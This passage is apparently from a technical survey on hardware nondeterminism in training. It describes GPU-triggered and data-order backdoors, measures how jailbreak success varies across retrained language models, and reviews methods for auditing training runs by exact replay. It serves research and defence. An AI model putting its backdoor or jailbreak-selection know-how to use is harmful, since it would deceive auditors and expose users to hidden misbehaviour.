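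Order has this effect because later steps can count for more. In the earlier example of estimating a mean by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the last number has a weight of 20% in the final estimate, and the number ten steps before it has a weight of about 2%. Putting the largest numbers last therefore raises the estimate without changing the data. Random shuffling makes a strongly biased order unlikely, but not if the attacker controls the shuffling. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack. Retraining with a fresh shuffle would remove the attacker's order, but a backdoor that disappears on retraining might also be an ordinary one near its threshold.

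In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used the type of GPU as the trigger, with no trigger in the picture itself. Their attacker alters a trained image classifier so that one chosen picture lies almost exactly on a decision boundary, then adjusts the model until rounding differences between two GPU types put the picture on different sides. The model then labels the picture correctly on one GPU and incorrectly on the other.

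The researchers tested the attack on three ImageNet classifiers and five GPU configurations, with 100 random pictures for each pair. Average success was at least 94%, except for one pair on one network, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack could also single out one GPU type from all the others, with success above 90% in most cases. It worked less well when the attacker tried to control several pictures at once.

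For the exception, ResNet-18 on the A100, the paper reports an average success rate of 75% ± 43%. This average is misleading because the attack always succeeded against three other configurations and never against the fourth, a partitioned A100 that produced bit-identical results. On some other models, the partitioned and ordinary A100 differed enough for the attack to work, so using the same type of chip doesn't guarantee the same results.

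Deterministic mode does not prevent a picture from getting different labels on different GPUs, because it only makes each GPU's own result repeatable. A tester who ran the picture 10,000 times on a GPU that classifies it correctly would never see the wrong label. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that testing a single GPU configuration is insufficient.

One GPU type may be enough to measure an attack's average success over many inputs, because default inference left the averages in the GraphSAGE experiment unchanged. For a decision about a particular input, or a model from an untrusted supplier, testers should use every GPU type that will run the model, with the real system's batch sizes and number formats. These tests require no retraining, and testers can start with the inputs that have the smallest margins, since rounding can flip those.

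Möller and colleagues found that changing the batch size removed some of their backdoors but left others intact, while switching to mixed precision cut attack success to between 10% and 25%. Fine-tuning on clean data worked much better, with a single gradient step reducing success to 6% for one network and below 1% for the other two. Fine-tuning also produces a new model, so attack success needs to be measured again afterward.

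## Jailbreak success on language models trained again from the same seed

The same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues show how much GPU noise alone can change which jailbreaks work. The backdoor studies could not show this for their attacks. The reruns were part of a larger experiment on whether the same jailbreaks work on different models trained from the same data.

### 150 models and 3,212 jailbreaks

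The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. It has three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 25 data recipes, which are ways of choosing, filtering and mixing text. The three runs have different pretraining seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They post-trained each base model twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

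The researchers attacked every model with 3,212 prompts, each wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak. Of these, 1,212 combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates, which are reusable texts that an attacker can insert any request into. They dropped prompts that overlapped with the post-training data.

Every model answered every prompt 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 1, so each token was drawn with the probability the model gave it. WildGuard, a language model built for such labeling, judged whether each response was a refusal. A prompt's success rate on a model is the share of coherent responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

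Each model therefore has a profile of 3,212 success rates. The researchers compared two models by the correlation between their profiles, which is high if the same prompts work relatively well on both. The correlation does not measure whether one model is more vulnerable overall.

### Correcting the correlation for noise

Twenty responses give only a rough success rate. If a prompt truly works half the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore have a measured correlation below 1. The study corrects for this by dividing the raw correlation by the reliabilities of the two profiles, ρ₁ and ρ₂:

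corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

A profile's reliability is the correlation expected between it and a second profile from 20 new responses by the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split the 20 responses into two sets of ten and correlated the resulting profiles. Because ten responses are noisier than 20, they converted this correlation, h, with the formula

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

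Suppose h is 0.90 for both models. Each reliability is then 1.80/1.90, or 0.947. A raw correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.77/0.947 = 0.81, and a raw correlation of 0.93 becomes 0.98. These numbers are close to typical values in the study.

The correction removes noise that varies independently from response to response, but not recurring errors, such as a judge always mislabeling a certain kind of refusal.

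### What models from one pretraining run share

Two models that shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds had a corrected correlation of 0.984 on average. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. The researchers had predicted that changing the data would matter at least as much as changing the pretraining seed, but changing the seed lowered the correlation 5.4 times as much as changing the data did.

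A correlation of 0.811 means that one model's profile accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the other's (0.811² = 0.66). Between two runs on the same data, only about seven prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run.

The difference matters more to someone who needs a dependable jailbreak. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model, 75.0% also reached 90% on another model from the same run. The figure fell to 60.9% when the other model came from a different run on the same data, and to 58.7% when it was trained on different data. All three are well above the 22% or so expected by chance, which is the share of prompts that reach 90% on a typical model. Sampling noise lowers all three figures, because a success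 rate measured from 20 responses can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold when the true rate is close to it.

Much of the agreement between runs comes from templates that work on most requests and requests that most models answer. When the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, the correlation was still 0.946 within a pretraining run but only 0.421 between runs on the same data. So separate runs agree fairly well on which templates are strong, but much less on which template works with which request.

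### Pretraining again from the same seed

A new pretraining seed changes the initial weights and the data order, but any new run also introduces new GPU noise. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the noise, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the released runs twice in full, with the same initial weights and data order and with deterministic mode off. Each rerun took about four days on eight GPUs. The researchers then post-trained the original and both reruns with four seeds each, which gave 16 pairs of models for every pair of runs.

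| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Pretraining seed, data, hardware and software | 0.851 |
| Pretraining seed and data only | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| Data only | 0.814 |

The values for a shared run and for shared data differ slightly from those above because they cover only the data recipe used in the repeated run.

The two reruns had the same pretraining seed, hardware and software, but their correlation was only 0.851. Their post-training seeds differed, and correcting for this in the same way as for sampling noise raises the correlation to about 0.87. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from GPU noise during pretraining. On average, the three same-seed pairs closed about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a shared run.

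Even this small benefit of a shared seed is uncertain. The reruns' correlation with the runs from the other two seeds averaged 0.824, so the reruns may have been more typical models than the released ones. On harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much, same-seed pairs agreed less than pairs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs, and both reruns repeated the same original run.

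Two further runs each combined the initial weights of one released run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. Standard errors that account for the choice of runs were 0.04 to 0.05, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The parameters of same-seed runs differed from the first training step. The difference appeared in the logged gradient size by steps 4 to 6 and in the logged loss slightly later. The researchers suspect that it began in the backward pass of attention, but they didn't isolate the cause. The two reruns ended at a normalized distance of 1.32, almost as far apart as runs with different seeds.

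Ordinary quality checks did not reveal this. The reruns' final losses on held-out text were 2.649 and 2.652, compared with an average of 2.655 for the three released runs. Their average benchmark scores were 58.1% and 57.8%, compared with 57.9%. A developer who looked only at these numbers would have considered the run reproduced.

The researchers had also expected their reproduction of a smaller, 150-million-parameter run to match the original's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to within 1% on every test set. The largest difference was 4.7%. They then trained a second copy for part of the run, and their two copies differed from each other by at least as much, so the 1% tolerance was smaller than the variation between runs.

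### Post-training again from the same seed

Post-training was far more repeatable. Chang and colleagues post-trained 12 models a second time with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the GPUs shared the work in the first stage. The corrected correlation between the old and new models was 0.9999, and refusal rates on each source of prompts changed by at most 2.23 percentage points. The parameters moved about a quarter as far as they did with a new post-training seed.

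Rounding differences in pretraining therefore changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as a new seed did, while those in post-training changed it very little. This fits the earlier evidence that small changes affect pretrained networks less than they affect untrained ones.

Changing the post-training seed affects how often a model refuses more than repeating the training with the same seed does. In a separate check on another language model, OLMo 2 1B, refusal rates on one source of prompts differed by up to 7.6 percentage points across three seeds for the last stage of post-training. A repeat with the same seed changed the refusal rate by at most 1.6 points on any source.

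A developer who repeats post-training on the same base model can expect most known jailbreaks to keep working, but only if the safety data stays the same. Replacing the safety examples lowered the correlation between old and new models from the same pretraining run to 0.558. The researchers had predicted it would stay above 0.811, the average for separate runs with the same safety data. Most of the drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset whose training examples were among those removed. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on prompts built from templates. The finding that the pretraining run matters more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data, with post-training held fixed.

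### How often jailbreaks work and which works best

Pretraining data affects how often jailbreaks succeed much more than which ones succeed. The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in the models' average success rates, the pretraining run 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. These shares are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the data recipe is 12% to 70%) and depend on the judge model. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the data recipe's share was 23% and the pretraining run's was 49%.

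The standard deviation of the average success rate was 3.5 percentage points between data recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs on the same data, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling noise added only 0.15, because it averages out over more than 60,000 responses per model. An estimate of a recipe's average from one model therefore has a standard error of about √(2.7² + 2.1²), or 3.4 points, which is about as large as the standard deviation between recipes. Averaging over three pretraining runs would reduce the error to 2.0 points.

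Comparing two data recipes using one model each put them in the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of six models per recipe. For recipes at least 2 points apart, the error rate was 14.8%. A paper that trains one model on each of two datasets and claims that one dataset makes models easier to jailbreak risks the same error.

Rankings of attacks were unstable too. The most successful of the 91 templates on one model was also the most successful on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. First place is a demanding test, because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts and several may have been nearly tied. But many larger leads also reversed:

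| Lead of one template over another | Reversed on a model from the same run | Reversed on a model from another run on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

If one template beats another by 15 points on a single model, a new pretraining run has about a one in four chance of reversing the order. The researchers chose this grouping after seeing the data, so it is exploratory. The figures compare runs with different seeds, but reruns with the same seed agreed only slightly more closely, so they are likely to show similar reversals.

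A model's profile is also distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Matching profiles across post-training seeds picked the correct run out of 75 every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. This could help someone trace an unlabeled model to its base, but after a change of safety data, 50 prompts identified the run only 14% of the time.

### Model size and the judge

All the full-size models had 1 billion parameters and came from one family with one post-training method. The gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs was larger at 150 and 300 million parameters (0.204 and 0.211) than at 1 billion (0.171). Results from three small sizes can't show whether the gap persists in the much larger models that companies deploy. Testing that would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single 7-billion-parameter pretraining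 run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times as many as one of their reruns, though on an older type of GPU.

WildGuard, the main judge, mistook many refusals for successful jailbreaks. When two of the researchers labeled 383 responses by hand, they counted about 30% as successful, while WildGuard counted 55%. It caught 98% of the real successes, but only 53% of the successes it reported were real. Correcting for this lowers the average success rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. The corrected figure still counts any answer that isn't a refusal, including harmless ones, so it overstates how often an attacker would get useful help.

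Judge errors could also inflate the correlations. Models from the same run write very similar responses, and if the judge makes the same mistake on those responses, the models look more alike than they are. To test this, the two researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs. By WildGuard's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the effect, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

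### Noise from fine-tuning, sampling and serving

Users often fine-tune a released model on their own data, which adds another source of variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times per setting, changing only the seed. Harmfulness scores varied most for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained for four epochs on the instruction dataset Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. If the scores are roughly normal, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than its base model, so a single run would have shown that fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but not by how much.

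Sampling adds noise even when the model doesn't change. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures, using five sampling seeds. Judging a single response gave the same verdict as judging several together 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt.

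A majority vote over three responses may be enough to tell whether a model usually refuses, but the success rate per response is more useful for security purposes because an attacker can keep trying. If a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, the vote would classify the prompt as refused 97% of the time, yet an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

At temperature 0, any remaining variation has to come from the arithmetic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how this happens on a server. The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City",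 and the responses diverged further after that.

The server returns the same bits if it processes exactly the same batch of requests again, but the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. With a large batch, each GPU processor can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one, this would leave some processors idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them, which changes the order of addition. Atomic additions were not the cause, because a language model's forward pass normally has none.

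Batch-invariant kernels avoid this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines had to change the three operations that contain sums:

- **Normalization**, which rescales the values for each token, keeps each sum on one processor even when others are idle.
- **Matrix products** use one way of dividing the work for all batch sizes. This made them about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.
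- **Attention** sums over all the earlier tokens, and splitting that sum is often necessary for speed. The kernel therefore fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

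Serving noise also affects answers at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* measured how token probabilities changed when a prompt shared its batch with different requests. The changes were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with are likely to have token probabilities in the more sensitive range.

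If traffic makes the probability of success fluctuate independently from one response to the next, a success rate averaged over many sampled responses is no noisier than it would be with a constant probability, because each response still succeeds with the average probability. A systematic difference in traffic, however, could bias a comparison, for example if a laboratory tests its undefended model at night and its defended model during the day.

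Chang and colleagues have some direct evidence that the choice of serving software had little effect on their results. They regenerated responses from several of their models with different serving software, and the corrected correlations with the original responses were between 0.997 and 1.004. Serving noise therefore can't explain why the correlation for the same-seed reruns was only 0.851.

### Measuring one source of noise at a time

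The sources are nested. A new pretraining run requires new post-training, and new post-training requires new responses. An experimenter can hold the earlier stages fixed by saving a checkpoint and the later ones by saving the responses:

| Noise to measure | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The labeling | The saved responses |
| Serving | The same requests at temperature 0 under different loads | The final checkpoint |
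| Sampling | The responses, with new sampling seeds | The final checkpoint and the order of addition, with batch-invariant kernels |
| GPU noise in post-training | Post-training with the same seed, deterministic mode off | The base checkpoint and safety data |
| Post-training seed | Post-training with new seeds, deterministic mode on | The base checkpoint and safety data |
| GPU noise in pretraining | Pretraining with the same seed, deterministic mode off | The pretraining data, machine type and post-training method |
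| Pretraining seed | Pretraining with new seeds, deterministic mode on | The pretraining data, machine type and post-training method |

When an earlier stage varies, the results always include noise from later stages. Using the same post-training seed for two base models doesn't cancel this noise, because the examples come in the same order but act on different parameters. The experimenter has to measure the later noise separately and subtract its variance.

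In the jailbreak study, single models from different pretraining runs on the same data varied by about 3.4 points in average success, while models from the same pretraining run varied by 2.1 points. The variation due to pretraining is therefore √(3.4² − 2.1²), or 2.7 points. An experimenter who skipped the second measurement would have overstated it by about a quarter.

Someone who can reach a model only through a company's server can repeat the same prompts at different times of day. This measures sampling and serving noise together, but a change in the results could also mean that the company has replaced the model.

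## Reproducing a run on other hardware to audit it

Anyone with a model's weights can attack it without training anything. Retraining is only necessary to find out how the weights were produced. A company that outsources training may want to know whether the contractor used only the agreed data, and a reviewer may suspect that a published model contains an undisclosed backdoor. Either could rerun the declared training recipe and compare the result with the model they received.

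Deterministic mode makes that comparison reliable only on the same type of GPU. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seeds and deterministic settings. The results repeated exactly on each type but differed between types, so an auditor using a different type of GPU gets different weights even if the trainer was honest.

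Hatta points out that even the most complete class of release under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which includes code, raw data, checkpoints and logs, can't ensure that a rebuilt model has the same weights as the original.

### Accepting a small difference

One response is to accept weights that are close enough. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, have the trainer save the weights every k steps and record the settings, the examples used in each step and a cryptographic signature of those examples. A verifier then takes four steps:

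1. Check that the initial weights fit the declared random distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and select the Q largest moves in each epoch.
3. Load the checkpoint before each selected move, repeat the k training steps on the recorded examples, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
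4. Accept the proof if every distance is at most a tolerance, δ.

The verifier checks the largest updates because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forger who takes shortcuts is likely to need large ones. This saves work but leaves much of the run unchecked. If each epoch has 1,000 steps and the verifier repeats one stretch of 100, then after ten epochs about 35% of the examples (0.9¹⁰) have never been in a checked stretch.

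The tolerance must be large enough to cover rounding differences between honest runs, which depend on the hardware, network, data, settings and k. Jia and colleagues recommend calibrating it in advance, and suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb. But a tolerance that large could in principle hide a small amount of undeclared training.

Longer gaps between checkpoints make the problem worse, because training magnifies differences. To accept the same-seed runs by Chang and colleagues, an auditor would need a tolerance about 8,000 times as wide after 100 steps as after one. Saving the weights at every step would allow a tight tolerance but take far more storage.

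In the follow-up paper *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that includes all seven original authors, identify the fixed tolerance as a fundamental problem. If δ is looser than necessary, a dishonest trainer may be able to use the slack to make a false proof pass. They therefore look for the smallest threshold that still accepts a chosen share of honest steps. Donaghy and colleagues add that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to create one.

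### What has to match for identical bits

If honest machines always produced the same bits, the tolerance could be zero. Donaghy and colleagues describe what this required for Open-1B, a language model whose training other people can replay on different hardware:

| Source of difference | What varies between machines | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each chip divides sums in its own way | Use one order everywhere |
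| Fused multiply-add | a × b + c may round once or twice | Use one convention everywhere |
| Subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs treat them as zero; CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | Each type of processor has its own generator | Calculate each number from the seed and its position |
| Averages | A CPU divides; an Nvidia GPU multiplies by a rounded reciprocal | Multiply by the same reciprocal everywhere |
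| Data order | The loader's order depends on the number of GPUs | Fix one sequence before dividing it among GPUs |
| Gradient sums across GPUs | The order depends on how the GPUs are connected | Use one order and replay it exactly |

Fixing the order of addition still allows parallel work, because a GPU can compute the entries of a matrix product in any order as long as it fixes the order of the additions within each entry.

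A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, while separate operations also round the product. For example, when rounding to three significant digits, a fused operation gives 0.0088 for 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, but separate operations round the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and give 0.01. Either convention works if every machine follows it. Open-1B avoids fused operations, whereas *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses them throughout.

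Donaghy and colleagues set the data order by cutting the training text into a single sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. The sequence depends on the seed and the list of files, but not on the cluster. With R GPUs, numbered from 0, window m goes to GPU m mod R. Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

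### Recording which way numbers rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU keep its own order of addition and use a log to correct the results:

1. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits.
2. If an output lies near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, the trainer logs which way it rounded.
3. The auditor repeats the training on another GPU and follows the log wherever its own output would have rounded the other way.
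4. Both parties hash their weights at regular checkpoints and compare the hashes. If the final results differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they disagree.

Rounding alone removes most differences, because they begin in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, but it fails near a midpoint. When rounding to whole numbers, a trainer with 2.4999 gets 2 and an auditor with 2.5001 gets 3, unless the auditor uses the rounding direction in the trainer's log. Using the logged direction everywhere would cause new errors. If the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore marks outputs far from a midpoint, and the auditor rounds those without using a logged direction.

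The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types in both the ResNet-50 and GPT-2 experiments. Logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes per training step on a simplified image network with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds per step on the full-size network.

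Storage is the main limitation. The ResNet-50 log takes 96 MB per step after compression, or about 7.5 terabytes for the whole run, although the auditor needs only about 25 corrections per step. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as proof-of-learning might require, would take more than 140 times as much space as their log. For ResNet-50, the log saves no space, because the model's 23 million weights take only about 92 MB per step in 32-bit form.

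The auditor also has to trust some of the trainer's rounding choices. A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could round the values closest to a rounding boundary either way and choose among the resulting models. All of these models would still come from the declared data and settings, so this is similar to training with many seeds and publishing the preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues consider this manipulation unlikely to produce a model the client would reject, but leave a full analysis to future work.

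### Settling a dispute by recomputing one operation

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the log by fixing the order of addition in the kernels themselves, using a library called RepOps. A client gives the same job to at least two trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, finds out who is wrong:

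1. The trainers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge. The trainers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until one training step remains.
2. For that step, each trainer sends a hash for every operation in the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ.
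3. If the trainers disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee consults the declared network or the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee computes that operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers rerun less than 6% of the training. Recomputing one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

An honest trainer wins every dispute, however many dishonest ones take part. But if all the trainers submit the same false result, no dispute arises. The client therefore needs trainers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault, and has to pay for at least two complete runs.

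RepOps also slows down each run. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, an older GPU with less memory. Training DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 312% longer on the A100 and 258% longer on the T4. The slowdown is smaller for large matrices because they have enough separate entries to keep the GPU busy. This version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per trainer, which rules out most large training runs.

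### Imitating a GPU on another processor

*HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trainer's kernels unchanged and has the auditor imitate the trainer's GPU on a CPU. The hard part is imitating the tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, because Nvidia doesn't fully document how they round.

Badash and colleagues worked out the rules by feeding the tensor cores chosen numbers. For example, to find out which products the hardware adds together, they made a group of large products cancel and checked whether the small products outside the group remained in the sum. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100's generation of GPUs adds the running total and the first eight products of a block, then adds the last eight to the result. The H100's generation adds the total and all 16 products at once, with one extra bit of precision. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding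 to the nearest value.

These rules can give very different answers. Suppose the second product is 1,024,000,000, the third is −1,024,000,000, the twelfth is 1, and the rest are zero. On an A100, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, so the answer is 1. On an H100, the 1 is too small relative to the large numbers to affect the sum, so the answer is 0.

The CPU simulator matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. This approach adds almost no overhead for the trainer, but Badash and colleagues haven't yet used it to reproduce a complete model. Convolutions and attention need further work, and the simulator can match the trainer's GPU only if that GPU adds in a repeatable order. It is also unclear how the paper's example of an A100 and an L40S returning different results fits with its later finding that the L40S's GPU generation follows the same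 structure as the A100's.

### Running one model on several GPUs

Repeating an attack on released weights requires reproducing only inference, not training. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, always choosing the most probable next token. With the default 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark got different responses on at least two of the GPUs.

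ReproFuse fixes the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Those layers produced identical bits on all three GPUs for every shape tested. The models' responses matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other combination, responses to 0.08% of problems differed because of the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't control.

More precise arithmetic reduces such differences but does not eliminate them. Rounding changes a token only when the gap between the two highest scores is very small. Cooper and colleagues found that, for small gaps, the share of tokens with a gap below a given size is roughly proportional to that size. Making the rounding differences ten times smaller therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement guarantees that none will change.

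They also found a source of false differences that could easily affect jailbreak tests. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the responses to up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to depend on the GPU but would have matched if the date hadn't changed. Experimenters should set a constant date in the template before comparing machines.

### Replaying one step of Open-1B

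Open-1B, released in September 2026, extends exact replay to a large training run on many GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s in six machines. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps.

For most of the run, each step used 288 small batches of four text sequences, six batches per GPU. An auditor with a single processor replays such a step as follows:

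1. Load the state before the step and rebuild the 288 batches in their original order.
2. Go through the 48 original GPUs in order. For each one, compute the gradients of its six batches and add them in sequence.
3. Within each machine, add the eight GPUs' gradients in order and average them.
4. Combine the six machines' gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did, ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆), and average them.
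5. Update the parameters, hash the new state and compare the hash with the published one.

The auditor can use an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU. The machine adds each of the 48 gradients to a running sum, so it never has to hold them all at once.

Replay takes a long time because one processor does the work of 48. Based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. Auditing a step between two published checkpoints may take longer, because the auditor first has to recreate the state before it.

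Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each audit some of the steps. How many steps they need to check depends on how many the trainer might have falsified. If 100 steps were false, auditing a random 3% of the run would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. If only one step was false, the auditors would have to check 95% of the run for the same chance. The paper reports no audits by outsiders. The team compared hashes when they restarted the run from earlier checkpoints, but only on their own cluster.

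### What exact replay costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared their training speed with that of optimized PyTorch, using the same network and data:

| Tokens per second, without hashing | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 |

The summary figure of a roughly fivefold slowdown is the 8-bit result on six machines. That comparison favors the reproducible system, because it used 8-bit arithmetic while PyTorch used 16-bit. With 16 bits in both systems, reproducible training was 12.2 times slower on one machine and 8.8 times slower on six. The gap was smaller on six machines partly because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch more. Open-1B also hashed its state at every step, which raises the 8-bit slowdown on six machines from 5.2 to 6.7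 times.

Adding gradients across machines in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard method on two machines, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six. The fixed-order method combines gradients between pairs of machines, so it works best when the number of machines is a power of two, and six machines need extra rounds of communication.

The 8-bit arithmetic may also affect the model itself. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained with the same recipe, a difference of about 22% in perplexity.

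For a small security experiment, publishing the weights, the exact software versions and the GPU model is usually easier than making the training reproducible across hardware. A reviewer can then attack the same weights or, if the script is fully deterministic, rent the same type of GPU and repeat the training. Reproducibility across hardware is more useful when the auditors can't obtain the trainer's hardware, or when the run is so large that many people with different machines have to share the audit.

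### What a matching hash proves

If every step of the reproduced run matches the original, the final weights are exactly what the declared code, data and seed produce. Undisclosed training examples or a secretly edited checkpoint would cause a mismatch. The audit also makes data-ordering attacks harder, because the seed and file list determine the order. The trainer could still try several seeds and publish the model they preferred.

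A match establishes for certain which documents to search for backdoors, but it doesn't show that the data is safe. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and about 80% of its tokens come from the web. If one of those web pages was written to plant a backdoor, the replay would reproduce the backdoor and the hashes would still match.

The calculation can also be repeatable but wrong. During development, Donaghy and colleagues found that their 8-bit attention kernel was producing zero gradients for part of the network. An auditor using the same kernel would have reproduced this error bit for bit. Auditors of the released model, like its developers, rely on RepOps, which the paper calls proprietary. Matching hashes from an independently written library would be stronger evidence.

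The audit also does not measure how the model responds to attacks. It covers only pretraining, so someone who post-trains Open-1B would need to make that stage replayable too, and then test the resulting model in the usual way.

The evidence for RepOps comes mainly from a company with a commercial interest in it. *OPEN-1B* lists a Gensyn affiliation for every author, and *Verde* lists one for eight of its nine. Gensyn's *Verde* page describes its network as a market for computing power that needs a way to verify untrusted suppliers, and Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company already uses both Verde and RepOps in its product Judge. Outsiders can test the central claim about Open-1B by replaying a step on their own hardware, but the speed comparisons would need a separate check on a similar cluster.

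## Choosing the number of runs and reporting the result

The number of training runs an experiment needs depends on the claim it has to support. One model is enough to support the claim "this released model complies with 64% of these jailbreak prompts." The claim "models trained this way comply with 64% of them" requires several trained models because it describes a recipe, which *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw. A claim that one attack is stronger than another also requires several trained models, unless it is only about a particular model.

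A large test set doesn't change this. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent either, so *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements when calculating standard errors.

### The error of an average over runs

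Suppose an experimenter trains R base models, post-trains each with P seeds, and collects N responses from every finished model. The variance of the average success rate is

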